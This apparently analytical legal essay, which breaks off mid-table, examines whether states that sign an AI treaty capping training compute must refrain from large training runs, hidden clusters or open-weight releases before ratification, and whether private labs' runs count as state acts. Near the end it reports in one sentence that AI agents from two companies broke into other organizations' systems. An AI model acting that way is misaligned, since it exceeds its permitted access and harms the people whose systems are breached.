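Any two states could bring Miotti's draft into force by ratifying it. If the first two had no frontier developers, the treaty would be in force within about two months without binding anyone able to train a frontier model. If the United States had signed but not ratified, it would still owe only a signatory's duty. If the United States and China were the first two to ratify, they would be under Article 18(b) for the 60 days before entry into force, long enough for two successive training runs of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s. The draft is open for signature only until it enters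 into force, so a state that came later would join in a single step, called accession, and would never owe the duty that comes from signing.

The last two of the fifteen articles in Scher and colleagues' draft cover revision, duration and withdrawal. No article covers signature, ratification or what states may do before the treaty enters into force. The draft also does not set the date of entry into force, although several provisions depend on it, including the 120-day deadline for declaring chips and the exemption for old models.

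Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty with no rule on entry into force takes effect once all the negotiating states have consented to be bound. That might be quick for two states, but in a large negotiation one slow parliament could delay the treaty for everyone. If the treaty does not mention ratification, it is also unclear whether Article 18(a) applies, because that provision covers states that have signed subject to ratification, acceptance or approval. If the negotiators meant signature alone to bind them, there would be no gap between signing and consenting for it to cover.

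In their appendices, Scher and colleagues recommend that governments prepare by tracking domestic clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before entry into force, sharing the locations of large data centers and not building covert ones. These recommendations would not bind a signatory, and they do not include postponing training runs.

*If Anyone Builds It* uses "shall", the usual word for a treaty obligation, while Scher and colleagues mostly write that each party "does not" do something. A reluctant state might argue that an agreement using "does not" was political, so Article 18 did not apply. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, adds to the confusion by using "signatories" to mean states already bound by the agreement.

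The duty is much weaker before ratification than after it. Under the withdrawal clause in Scher and colleagues' agreement, a party would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, hand over or disable its large chip clusters. A signatory could leave without notice by announcing that it would not ratify, and it could keep its clusters.

### Stating the purpose broadly or narrowly

Suppose a signatory completes a run of 10^26 FLOP before ratifying a treaty that caps runs at 10^24, and keeps the model on secure servers. The signatory has a good defense if the treaty's purpose is to limit the size of runs after entry into force, because the cap will still work as planned. But if the purpose is to halt progress toward superintelligence, the run looks like the conduct the treaty was meant to stop.

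A still broader purpose might help the signatory again. In the preamble of MIRI's draft, the parties express their conviction that preventing advances in AI will reduce the risk of human extinction from superintelligence. MIRI says the preamble gives reducing that risk as the primary purpose, but no sentence in it does so. If the parties had agreed only to reduce the risk, a signatory could claim that its training run served the purpose, perhaps by producing a model for safety research or by keeping a less careful rival from taking the lead. Other states might find this unconvincing, but they would be arguing about evidence and forecasts instead of the treaty's words.

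The parties may also have different reasons for wanting the same limit on AI development. Finke points out that some could worry about rogue AI and others about military instability, engineered pandemics or unemployment. Each concern makes a different act seem worst in the period between signature and entry into force. A state worried about pandemics may consider an open-weight release more damaging than a much larger training run whose model stays in a secure facility.

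The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons prohibits the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Scher and colleagues considered this too narrow a model because it would not stop someone from testing such a weapon or making one by accident. They therefore extended Article I of their own agreement to activities that materially advance toward superintelligence, but qualified this with "as described in this Agreement", which lets a signatory argue that only the listed limits count.

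Drafters can use the preamble to specify what would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. For example, the parties could recognize that "training runs above 10^24 FLOP begun after signature would defeat the object and purpose of this Treaty". A preamble cannot create the obligation, but Article 18 already does, and this sentence would settle what the obligation protects. States that want to remain free to begin such runs before entry into force could instead seek wording that applies the limits only to runs begun after it.

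Agreeing on the compute threshold would be the hard part. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would put nearly every leading developer's next model in conflict with the treaty's purpose from the day of signature, before any legislature had voted. Negotiators might find it easier to set the threshold at the largest training run completed by that day, which would let companies continue at their present scale but not go beyond it.

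## Whether training runs, compute buildups and model releases would breach the duty

Even when a treaty's purpose is clear, lawyers disagree about how much damage an act must do to "defeat" it. *Treaty Signature* (Bradley 2011) found almost no state practice that clarifies what the duty requires and only a few judgments, most of them much older than the Vienna Convention, so any application of the duty to AI is an inference.

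A signatory does not have to comply with a treaty before it enters into force, though some lawyers have implied that it does. *Unratified Treaties, Domestic Politics, and the U.S. Constitution* (Bradley 2007) quotes the law professor Thomas Franck, who in 1996 described the duty as one "not to act in a manner inconsistent with the agreement". The treaty lawyer Anthony Aust calls this kind of argument clearly wrong, because it would leave ratification with no purpose. So a signatory of an AI treaty may do some of the things that the treaty will prohibit, and there are at least four competing tests for deciding which.

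### Four tests for defeating a treaty

Under the narrowest test, an act breaches the duty only if it would make the treaty impossible to perform or pointless. The test goes back to 1935, when a Harvard research project tried to write down the law of treaties. The Harvard draft gave a signatory no duty to perform the treaty, but in some circumstances required it not to make performance by any party "impossible or more difficult". J. L. Brierly, who first led the International Law Commission's work on treaties, considered even this a moral obligation and not a legal one. Hersch Lauterpacht, who led the work later, thought it was law, but only against action "deliberately aimed at depriving the other party of the benefits" of the treaty. Bradley concludes from this history that the duty covers only acts that would substantially undermine the parties' ability to comply with the treaty, or to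 benefit from it, after ratification. For example, a state clearly breaches the duty if it destroys certain objects before ratifying a treaty that requires it to return them.

A second test is "manifest intent", which Jan Klabbers argued for in a 2001 article that Bradley cites. Under this test, a signatory breaches the duty if its conduct plainly shows that it means to undermine the treaty. Lauterpacht's phrase "deliberately aimed" supports this reading, as does Humphrey Waldock's later draft, which refers to acts "calculated to frustrate the objects of the treaty". Governments seldom admit to such intentions, so other states would have to infer them from secrecy, timing or the lack of an innocent explanation. The test would also excuse a well-meant act that did as much damage as a hostile one.

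Under a third and wider test, a signatory must respect the treaty's essential provisions. Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks, two American law professors, wrote that "core treaty obligations attach earlier" than ratification, when a state signs. Rydberg quotes a similar claim that signatories of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to observe most of its basic prohibitions, including those on developing and producing chemical weapons, before it entered into force. Klabbers objected that if breaking a provision is enough to defeat a treaty, the treaty in effect becomes law on signature. Rydberg takes the middle position that breaking a core provision may destroy the treaty's reason for existing, but does not always do so.

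The fourth test is whether the state could undo the act once the treaty entered into force. Mark Feldman, then the US State Department's deputy legal adviser, described a similar standard in 1980, when he told a senator that in most cases signatories must avoid steps that would "render impossible future application of the treaty when ratified". An act that the state can reverse on the treaty's first day does not make future application impossible.

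But an act can be irreversible without defeating a treaty's purpose. Bradley considers a state that signs a treaty against the death penalty and continues executing people until it ratifies. Nobody can undo the executions, but the state can still comply fully afterwards, and the treaty never protected the people the state executed. So an irreversible act matters only if it damages something the treaty was meant to secure. For example, the electricity used in a training run cannot be recovered, but that loss would not matter because an AI treaty would not aim to save electricity.

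### What the United States claimed about Soviet weapons

The US government has accused another state of breaching the duty under two arms control treaties. The first was SALT II, a treaty to limit American and Soviet strategic weapons, which the two countries' leaders signed on 18 June 1979. It was never ratified. President Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. In Article I, reproduced in NTI's *SALT II Treaty*, the parties agreed to limit the number and quality of these weapons and to show restraint in developing new types.

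In January 1984 the White House sent Congress a report on Soviet compliance with arms control agreements. According to its fact sheet, published by the Reagan Library (1984), the United States and the Soviet Union had a legal duty not to defeat SALT II, which lasted until the United States made clear in 1981 that it would not ratify the treaty. The White House found that the Soviet Union had broken a legal obligation during that time by encrypting radio signals from its missile tests, which SALT II banned when it impeded verification. The White House also found that the Soviet Union had "probably" breached the duty through its activities with the SS-16, a missile it had promised not to produce, test or deploy.

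Neither finding fits the narrowest test well. The Soviet Union could have stopped encrypting its signals and dismantled any SS-16s on the day SALT II entered into force, although the United States could never have recovered the data from earlier missile tests. The fact sheet's reasoning is close to the essential-provisions test, because it sets out what the treaty prohibited and then finds a breach without explaining why the conduct would have defeated the treaty as a whole.

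The other treaty, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, is a closer parallel to a limit on training runs. It prohibited underground nuclear tests of more than 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976. In 1984 neither country had ratified it or ruled out doing so. The White House considered both still bound not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and found that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". So the US government has claimed that a signatory can breach its duty by exceeding a numerical limit on the size of a single event, even though it could easily keep its next test below the limit.

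This evidence has weaknesses. A government accusing its rival is not a neutral interpreter of the law, and the White House admitted that its evidence on both the SS-16 and the nuclear tests was ambiguous. Both countries had also said separately that they would observe the 150-kiloton limit, so it is hard to know how much the signature mattered by itself. The United States was less clear about the duty when its own tests were at issue. After the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, President Clinton insisted that his signature still bound the country, but the legal scholar Sean Murphy thought it unclear whether the remaining duty ruled out nuclear tests.

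### Five acts under a hypothetical treaty

Suppose the United States and China sign a treaty to prevent anyone from building an AI system that people cannot control. The treaty caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP. It requires each country to declare all clusters of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents soon after entry into force, and it prohibits publishing the parameters of any model that fails an agreed test for dangerous capabilities. The treaty does not mention models trained before it enters into force.

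The table shows whether five acts between signature and entry into force would breach Article 18 under each test. It covers only acts that a government carries out or orders itself, because responsibility for private companies raises separate questions.

| Act | Performance impossible or pointless | Manifest intent | Essential provision | Cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order for 300,000 H100-equivalents | No | Unlikely | No | No |
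| Hidden cluster | Possibly | Probably | Probably | Not usually |
| Training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, begun after signature | Probably not | Depends on timing and secrecy | Yes | Probably |
| Hosted release of a dangerous model | No | Unlikely | No | No |
| Open-weight release of a dangerous model | Probably | Depends on what the government knew | Yes | Yes |

### Chips that inspectors can still count

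An order for 300,000 H100-equivalents would probably not breach the duty under any of the tests. The chips would cost about $9 billion at 2025 prices and, at the efficiency assumed earlier, could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks. But the treaty does not limit how many chips a country may own, so the buyer breaks no provision. Once the treaty is in force, the buyer can declare the chips, inspectors can monitor them, and both countries can benefit from the cap as planned. The buyer can also resell the chips or turn them off. As for intent, a government that buys chips openly has an obvious innocent explanation, since companies need them to serve customers.

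The answer might change if the treaty required cuts. Bradley imagines a treaty that requires states to reduce their weapons by a certain percentage, and a signatory that secretly and substantially increases its stock before ratifying. He thinks the duty might cover this but is less certain than he is about the destroyed objects. Suppose two countries each have a million H100-equivalents and promise to cut their stocks by 30 percent when the treaty enters into force. If one of them first buys another 300,000, it will end up with 910,000 instead of 700,000. It will have made the required cut, but the other country will have lost most of the reduction it expected. If the treaty measured the cut from stocks at signature, the buyer would gain nothing from the extra purchase.

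A hidden cluster is a harder case, even if it is much smaller. With 20,000 H100-equivalents, a government could complete a run at the cap in about five months. It would not have to declare the cluster before entry into force, so silence alone would break no provision. But active concealment would hinder the verification on which the cap depends. In the nearest precedent, the Soviet encryption, the White House treated interference with verification as a breach in itself, regardless of what the encrypted tests would have revealed.

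Under the first test, much depends on whether the government intends to declare the cluster later and whether anyone could then verify the declaration. A government can reveal a hidden building in a day, but if it has destroyed the purchase records and moved chips among many sites, inspectors may never establish how many chips there were. Doubts about the missing chips could make the cap useless. Such concealment is the main exception to the rule that chip buildups are reversible. Intent would be easier to infer than in most cases, but secrecy alone would not prove bad faith, because governments also hide computing sites for ordinary military reasons.

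### A trained model stays trained

A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is five times the cap, so it would clearly breach the duty under the essential-provisions test. It would not breach the duty under the narrowest test, because both countries could still obey the cap from the treaty's first day.

The run might still deprive the other country of something it had bargained for, and how much would depend on who carried it out. Grok 4's training run was already about this size, so a second American model of the same scale might change little. But if China had no such model at signature, the cap would have preserved an American lead, and a Chinese run before entry into force could erase it. The United States might claim this lead as a benefit that it "legitimately hoped to achieve", in Lauterpacht's phrase. China could reply that the treaty exists to prevent uncontrollable AI and contains nothing about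 keeping any country ahead. Given that purpose, China would have the better argument, unless the negotiating record showed that both sides had accepted the lead as part of the deal.

Whether anyone could undo the training run depends on what happens to the model. Under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention, which Bradley discusses in his chapter on signature, a treaty by default does not bind a party in relation to acts completed or situations that ended before it entered into force. A finished training run is a completed act, but a stored model is a continuing situation, so the treaty could require its owner to delete it or lock it away without applying retroactively. The hypothetical treaty does not require this, so the model would remain available to its owner after entry into force.

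Even a requirement to delete such models would only partly solve the problem. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Inspectors could not verify its deletion as they could the scrapping of a battleship, because the government might have kept a copy. Sealing the model in a jointly guarded facility would leave the same doubt. The developer's engineers would also remember what they had learned, and might already have used the large model to train smaller ones that fell below the cap.

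Timing provides much of the evidence about intent. A run that a government had announced and budgeted for before negotiations began would look like ordinary business. A run that it conducted in secret, on borrowed chips, and finished the week before entry into force would be harder to explain. But even this would not show beyond doubt that the government meant to undermine the treaty, since it might only have wanted insurance.

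A single training run whose model stays on secure servers would probably not meet the high threshold for "defeat". That conclusion is much less certain if the model is far more capable than any that existed when the treaty was signed.

### Published parameters cannot be recalled

A developer that only hosts a model on its own servers does not break the hypothetical treaty's ban, even if the model fails the treaty's test for dangerous capabilities, because the ban covers only publication. The developer can also withdraw the model when the treaty enters into force. Some effects would last. Customers might have used the model to plan an attack, or collected enough of its answers to train an imitation. But these effects would rarely make a treaty about controlling AI pointless, and commercial release has an obvious innocent motive. If the treaty also banned hosted releases, the result under the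 essential-provisions test would change, but the release would still be largely reversible.

An open-weight release of the same model would break the publication ban and could not be undone. It also comes closest to breaching the duty under the narrowest test, because it would affect the other party's ability to comply as well as the publisher's. If an American laboratory published the model, China would have no reliable way to stop people in China from copying and running it. The Harvard draft covers this kind of harm by referring to making performance difficult for "any party". Countries outside the treaty, which have no obligations under it, would also have the model.

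The release would not always breach the duty. If equally dangerous models were already public, one more would do little harm to the treaty. The ban could also still apply to all later models, so a government might argue that the release had put only one model out of many beyond the treaty's reach. That argument holds for a model just over the danger threshold, but not for one much more dangerous than the rest, because the ban's main purpose would be to contain such models. Lauterpacht's example of the departing state that sells off public property depends on the same judgment of scale.

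A government could probably defend its intentions if it had approved the release before anyone tested the model. Defending them would be much harder if its own testers had warned that the model would fail and the government had rushed to release it before the ban took effect.

### Hard cases

Suppose a developer has completed 3 × 10^26 FLOP of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP training run when the treaty is signed. Article 18 requires a signatory to refrain from certain acts, and continuing a run is an act, so the duty can still cover the rest of the run even though it started before signature. But Bradley understands the duty as a ban on changing the status quo in a way that removes the other side's reasons for agreeing. If the other country knew about the run when it signed, it agreed despite the run and could have asked for it to stop. It would have a stronger complaint if the developer had hidden the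 run during negotiations or later doubled its planned size. Continuing a run that was still below the 10^26 FLOP cap at signature is also easier to criticize, because the developer could stop at the cap and keep a lawful model.

Next, suppose the government uses its 300,000 new chips for many runs, each just below the cap. Each run takes a little under ten days, so about 30 would fit into a ten-month gap. These runs would all be lawful if they began after entry into force, so they can hardly defeat the treaty by beginning earlier. Developers also have good reasons to train many models, since they learn which methods work by comparing them.

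The case would be different if five of those runs trained the same model in succession. That model would have received nearly 5 × 10^26 FLOP and would differ from one that clearly exceeded the cap only in the pauses between runs. Under the essential-provisions test, whether this breaches the duty depends on whether the treaty adds the runs together. The manifest-intent test may be more useful, because if the developer had no technical reason for the pauses, their most likely purpose was to get around the cap.

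Ordinary research into better training methods would not breach the duty, because the hypothetical treaty does not restrict research and its negotiators must have known that methods improve. But such research could have lasting effects. At the rate of improvement assumed earlier, a developer could after about 18 months train a model within the cap that was as capable as one that needed 5 × 10^26 FLOP at signature. This progress would be harder to reverse than any chip purchase, because researchers cannot be made to forget the new methods.

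Research into hiding training runs from inspectors might breach the duty, because it would have little use except to evade the treaty. Other research could also breach it under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, which restricts research that advances toward superintelligence. Publishing a major new training method before that agreement took effect would resemble an open-weight release, since anyone could use the method and nobody could withdraw it.

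The most serious case is a training run that might produce the uncontrollable system the treaty exists to prevent. If it did, the treaty would have failed before it entered into force, and the run would breach the duty under three of the four tests. It would not breach the duty under the manifest intent test, because a developer that hopes to keep control does not mean to defeat the treaty, however reckless it is.

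Before the run, though, a government can only estimate the chance that it will produce such a system. Article 18 prohibits acts that "would" defeat a treaty, and a run with a 2 percent chance of producing the system probably would not. Read literally, the article would then condemn the run only after it had produced the system, when a legal claim would be of no use. A better reading would judge the act by what the government knew when the run began. If its own experts saw a serious chance of losing control, going ahead would be hard to reconcile with the good faith on which the duty rests. No court has endorsed this reading, and it doesn't settle how large a chance is too large.

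It also makes the ordinary run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP harder to defend. Scher and colleagues say they prefer a low threshold because nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. If negotiators set a cap for that reason, they have agreed that every run above it carries some danger. A government could still reply that the risk from its run was tiny, especially if other models of that size had proved harmless, but it could not say this about a run ten times larger than any before it.

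### Reading the duty widely or narrowly

Supporters of a wide duty can point to a 1928 arbitration, *Megalidis v. Turkey*. Turkey had seized a Greek national's property after signing a peace treaty with Greece but before the treaty entered into force. The tribunal held the seizure invalid because signatories could not do anything that "might impair the operation of its clauses". "Might" covers risks, and "impair" requires much less damage than "defeat". On this standard, a government could hardly begin a training run at five times the agreed cap. However, Turkey had become a party to the treaty by the time of the decision, so the case may be weak support for binding a state that never ratifies. In 1926, in a dispute between Germany and Poland, the Permanent Court of International Justice had declined to decide whether signatories owed any such duty.

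There is also an argument from principle in Rogoff (1980), *The International Legal Obligations of Signatories to an Unratified Treaty*, which bases the duty on abuse of rights, the idea that a state may not use its legal freedom in a way that wrongs others. Rogoff thinks the law should encourage states to restrain themselves when they expect a binding agreement. This reasoning fits an AI treaty well. Each country would accept the cap because the other did, and a country that held back between signature and entry into force would be worse off if its rival did not.

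Someone who reads the duty narrowly should also give this some weight. Bradley argues that the duty has little relevance to human rights treaties, since one country's abuses do not stop another from complying or deprive it of a direct benefit. In arms control, one country's actions can do either. Roberto Ago, a member of the International Law Commission, recalled that the drafters of Article 18 had been thinking mainly of treaties between two states, which would include the hypothetical treaty. Even under Bradley's test, a training run that leaves one country with a large and lasting advantage might substantially undermine the other's benefit from the treaty.

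The text, however, favors a narrow reading. Article 19 of the Vienna Convention prohibits reservations that are "incompatible with" a treaty's object and purpose, while Article 18 prohibits only acts that would "defeat" it, which suggests more serious harm. States that want central provisions to apply early can agree on provisional application under Article 25, and they would have little need for that if signature already had the same effect. A wide duty would also cause constitutional problems in the United States, where a treaty normally needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Bradley accepts that a president, as commander-in-chief, might be able to promise alone not to test certain weapons. That power probably does not extend to stopping a commercial training run.

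A wide duty might also help the treaty less than its supporters expect. Bradley warns that it could make states slower to sign and quicker to renounce their signatures. Swaine (2003), in *Unsigning*, adds that effective interim obligations could destabilize multilateral treaties, because a signatory can leave at once, whereas a state that has ratified must usually give notice. If signing the hypothetical treaty stopped every run above 10^26 FLOP, a government whose developer was a month from finishing one would have an obvious reason to delay signing until the run was complete.

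The narrow reading is more convincing on the text and drafting history, and it would probably permit the run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. But relying on it would be awkward for the United States, because China could cite the White House's 1984 findings, which accused the Soviet Union, as a signatory, of exceeding a 150-kiloton limit.

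## Whether a signatory must restrain private AI companies

Frontier training runs are usually carried out by companies, and a company's acts do not automatically count as acts of its home state. This issue did not arise in the White House's 1984 complaint, because the missiles being tested belonged to the Soviet state. Suppose a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would breach the Article 18 duty if the US government carried it out. If a private laboratory carried it out instead, the United States would be responsible only if the law treated the run as an act of the state, or if allowing the run were itself a breach.

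### When a company's run counts as the state's

Rules of attribution determine when someone's conduct counts as a state's. The International Law Commission set them out in its *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The Draft Articles are not a treaty, but international courts often apply them as customary law. Private conduct is generally not attributed to the state, so a commercial training run that a developer plans and funds on its own would not be attributable to the United States.

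Under Article 4, the conduct of a state organ is always an act of the state. Ministries, armed forces and courts are organs, and so are regional governments, even where the constitution gives the central government no power over them. In 1999 the International Court of Justice told the United States that the governor of Arizona had to act in line with the country's international undertakings. A training run by a Californian state agency would therefore count as an act of the United States, just as one by the Department of War would. Under Article 7, officials' conduct counts even when they exceed their authority, so a military laboratory that ignored an order to stop training would still put its government in breach.

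Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that exercise public powers under national law. If the law gives a railway company police powers, the arrests it makes are acts of the state, but its ticket sales are not. Training a model is more like selling tickets than making arrests. If a law let one company allocate scarce chips among its competitors, the state would be responsible for the allocations but not for the company's own training runs.

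A training run under a defense contract could fall under Article 8, which covers private conduct on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. If the Department of War ordered a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the run would be attributable to the United States. Many contracts are less specific. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), in May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their capabilities on its classified networks. An agreement to use a company's models is not an instruction to train a new one, even if the revenue helps pay for the training.

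A contractor might also exceed its instructions. Suppose the department orders a run just under the treaty's cap, and the contractor continues to five times the cap without telling anyone. A state that gives lawful instructions is not generally responsible if a contractor carries them out unlawfully. But if officials managed the run themselves, the state would probably be responsible for all of it.

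Paying for a data center does not give a government control over what its tenants train there. In the 1980s the United States funded and supported the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that the contras' abuses would count as American acts only if there was proof that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. In 1999 the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test of "overall control", but that test still required more than financing and equipping an armed group.

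State ownership is also not enough to attribute a company's conduct to the state, because international law generally treats a company as separate from its owner. In 1987 the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal declined to attribute to Iran a seizure of property by its state-owned oil company, because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to direct the seizure. In other cases the tribunal found such proof and attributed the conduct to Iran. A training run at China Telecom, a state-owned operator that trains its own language models, would therefore count as China's conduct if the government had used its ownership to bring the run about, though outsiders would find this hard to prove.

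A government can also become responsible for a private training run afterwards if it acknowledges and adopts the run as its own, under Article 11 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. In 1980 the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for the continuing occupation of the US embassy in Tehran. Militants had begun the occupation on their own, but Iran's leaders then approved it and decided to prolong it. A government that bought a finished model would not be adopting the run that produced it, but one that took over the model and declared the run part of a national program might be.

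### Licenses, subsidies and inaction

Even if a training run counts as private conduct, the government's own decisions about it are acts of the state. The Court drew the same distinction with the contras, holding the United States responsible for its own support but not for everything the rebels did. A decision to grant a license, subsidy or export approval could therefore breach Article 18 if that decision would itself defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

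A license would be the easiest of these to challenge. If national law bans runs above 10^26 FLOP without permission, an official who permits one five times that size removes the legal obstacle and knows that the run will follow. Some subsidies would be easier to challenge than others. A tax credit for all data centers supports training in general, and states that agree to a treaty without chip limits expect companies to keep buying chips. A grant for one run above the cap is much closer to ordering that run. Whether an export approval for chips could be challenged depends largely on whether the officials knew what the buyer planned to train.

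Other states can therefore challenge a government's decisions about training runs only if it reviews those runs. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to create a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order states that the framework does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

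Voluntary review can still end in something like approval. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested the company's Fable 5 model before release and approved its deployment (The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Even informal approval is an act of the state and can have legal consequences. In 1988 a panel under the world trade rules of the time found that Japan had unlawfully restricted chip exports, partly through "administrative guidance" to manufacturers. The guidance was not formally binding, but the panel found that Japan had put heavy pressure on the companies. Still, if a developer could have gone ahead without asking, it would be harder to argue that the government's approval defeated the treaty.

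Lawyers could disagree more seriously about a government that does nothing. Under Article 2 of the Commission's articles, a wrongful act can consist of an "action or omission", but an omission is wrongful only if some rule required the state to act. Supporters of a duty to prevent private runs could cite the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British ships about mines in its waters. The Court said a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights. Supporters could also appeal to good faith, because a signatory could gain as much from a private run as from a public one. If Article 18 covered only what governments do themselves, it would have little effect on an industry run by companies.

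The wording of Article 18 suggests that a signatory need not restrain private companies, since "refrain from acts" is an odd way to tell a state to stop other people from acting. When states want a treaty to regulate private conduct, they usually say so in the text. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to prohibit people on its territory from doing what the convention forbids the party itself to do. The Council of Europe's AI convention has a separate provision on private actors, which requires each state either to apply the convention's main obligations to them or to take other appropriate measures. The Dutch government's treaty database shows that Norway, when it signed, chose to apply the obligations. The EU did so when it ratified, through its AI Act, while Ukraine promised other measures. The database lists no declaration by the United States.

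A duty of prevention would also cause a constitutional problem in the United States. Under Article 32 of the Commission's articles, a state cannot use its internal law to excuse breaking an international obligation. The United States could therefore breach the duty because its president lacked a power that only Congress can grant, even though the period between signature and entry into force exists partly so that Congress can decide whether to grant it.

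A general duty to ban private training runs is hard to defend. A signatory more plausibly has a narrower duty not to order, license or specifically fund a run that would defeat the treaty's purpose, and not to use a company as cover for one. The hardest case is a government that already has the power to stop a company from publishing a dangerous model, knows that publication would make the treaty useless, and chooses not to intervene. Good faith arguably requires the government to act, but no court has decided this question.

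### What Washington could order

Signing a treaty gives a president no new power over American companies. In 1952 the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized it. In 2008 it held that President George W. Bush could not make Texas courts follow a judgment of the International Court of Justice without legislation from Congress. The United States had ratified the treaties behind that judgment, so a president relying only on a signature would have a weaker case. (Whether a president can promise other governments to observe interim limits is a separate matter.)

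No US federal statute limits the size of a training run. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to make developers report runs above 10^26 operations. The order required only disclosure, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Export controls have proved more powerful. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered even foreigners working for Anthropic in the United States, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that it had done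 so by the end of the same day.

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an existing regulation lets officials require licenses where exports might reach a hostile state's military intelligence. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the first power. Other experts doubted that either power applied, because customers use these models remotely and the export regulations do not control remote access. The department withdrew the requirement on 30 June. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on future releases.

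The episode suggests that the executive can stop a release within hours, even on doubtful legal grounds, if the company would rather comply than risk prosecution. It is weaker evidence that the executive could stop a training run, because export controls regulate who may receive a technology. A run by American staff in Tennessee exports nothing if the finished model stays there. An order could still disrupt the work by barring foreign employees from it, as Lutnick's did until he exempted Anthropic's own staff on 26 June. But a court might well reject the use of export controls to enforce a compute cap that Congress had not approved.

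The government can also pressure companies as their customer. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The administration responded by putting the company on a national security blacklist, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without any reported order. A president could similarly pressure companies to pause training, but a company willing to lose government business could refuse.

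Congress could provide a firmer basis. The American AI Security Act, which two representatives introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model and could extend the review by up to 30 more. MeriTalk notes that a developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. The bill would regulate deployment, so a company could still train a model of any size and keep it for internal use.

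Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, but with a Republican president the scope and timing of any AI law remain uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats 56 of the 100 Senate seats. That is 11 short of the two-thirds needed to approve a treaty if every senator votes. An ordinary statute needs fewer votes, so Congress could pass one that lets the president enforce interim limits before the Senate approves the treaty.

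### What Beijing could order

The Chinese government has a clearer legal route. The Administrative Licensing Law lets the State Council, China's cabinet, create a licensing requirement by its own decision when necessary, so it could require permission for large training runs before China ratified a treaty. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which normally meets every two months, approves important treaties and can also pass statutes. It could approve the treaty and the law to enforce it in one session.

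China's existing AI rules would not be enough by themselves. The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require security assessments for some services offered to the public, but exempt companies that develop models without offering them to people in mainland China. The measures would therefore not cover an internal training run above a treaty's cap.

The Chinese government would therefore have more trouble claiming that it could not stop a run. If Article 18 includes a duty to take reasonable measures to prevent one, that duty would demand more of a government with more power to act. The United States and China could then sign the same text and owe quite different things in practice. American negotiators might welcome this, but Chinese negotiators would have good reason to object and could ask for the treaty to set out both governments' interim duties.

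### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document commits the companies to monitor their models during training and deployment and to prevent the models from hacking into other systems. Each company is to have an internal team to check these controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of its board, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

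*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". It mentions making the commitments law only as a step that may make sense "over time". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or single testing method. None of its four layers of controls caps training compute or requires a company to pause, so the president could not use the accord to enforce an interim limit.

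The accord could still have indirect legal effects. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. A company that publicly promised to hold back on training until a treaty entered into force, then trained in secret, might face claims that it had misled customers or investors.

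A joint promise by several companies may also create antitrust risk. Crowell & Moring think the regular standard-setting meetings provided for in the accord may raise this concern, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. If a government wanted its leading developers to pause together before ratification, they would be safer acting under a statute than on an informal request.

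### How quickly companies have paused

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily paused some training in 2026 after their AI agents broke into other organizations' systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) covers its August pauses, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers its own, and the Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's September pause.

| Company | What it paused | For how long |
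|---|---|---|
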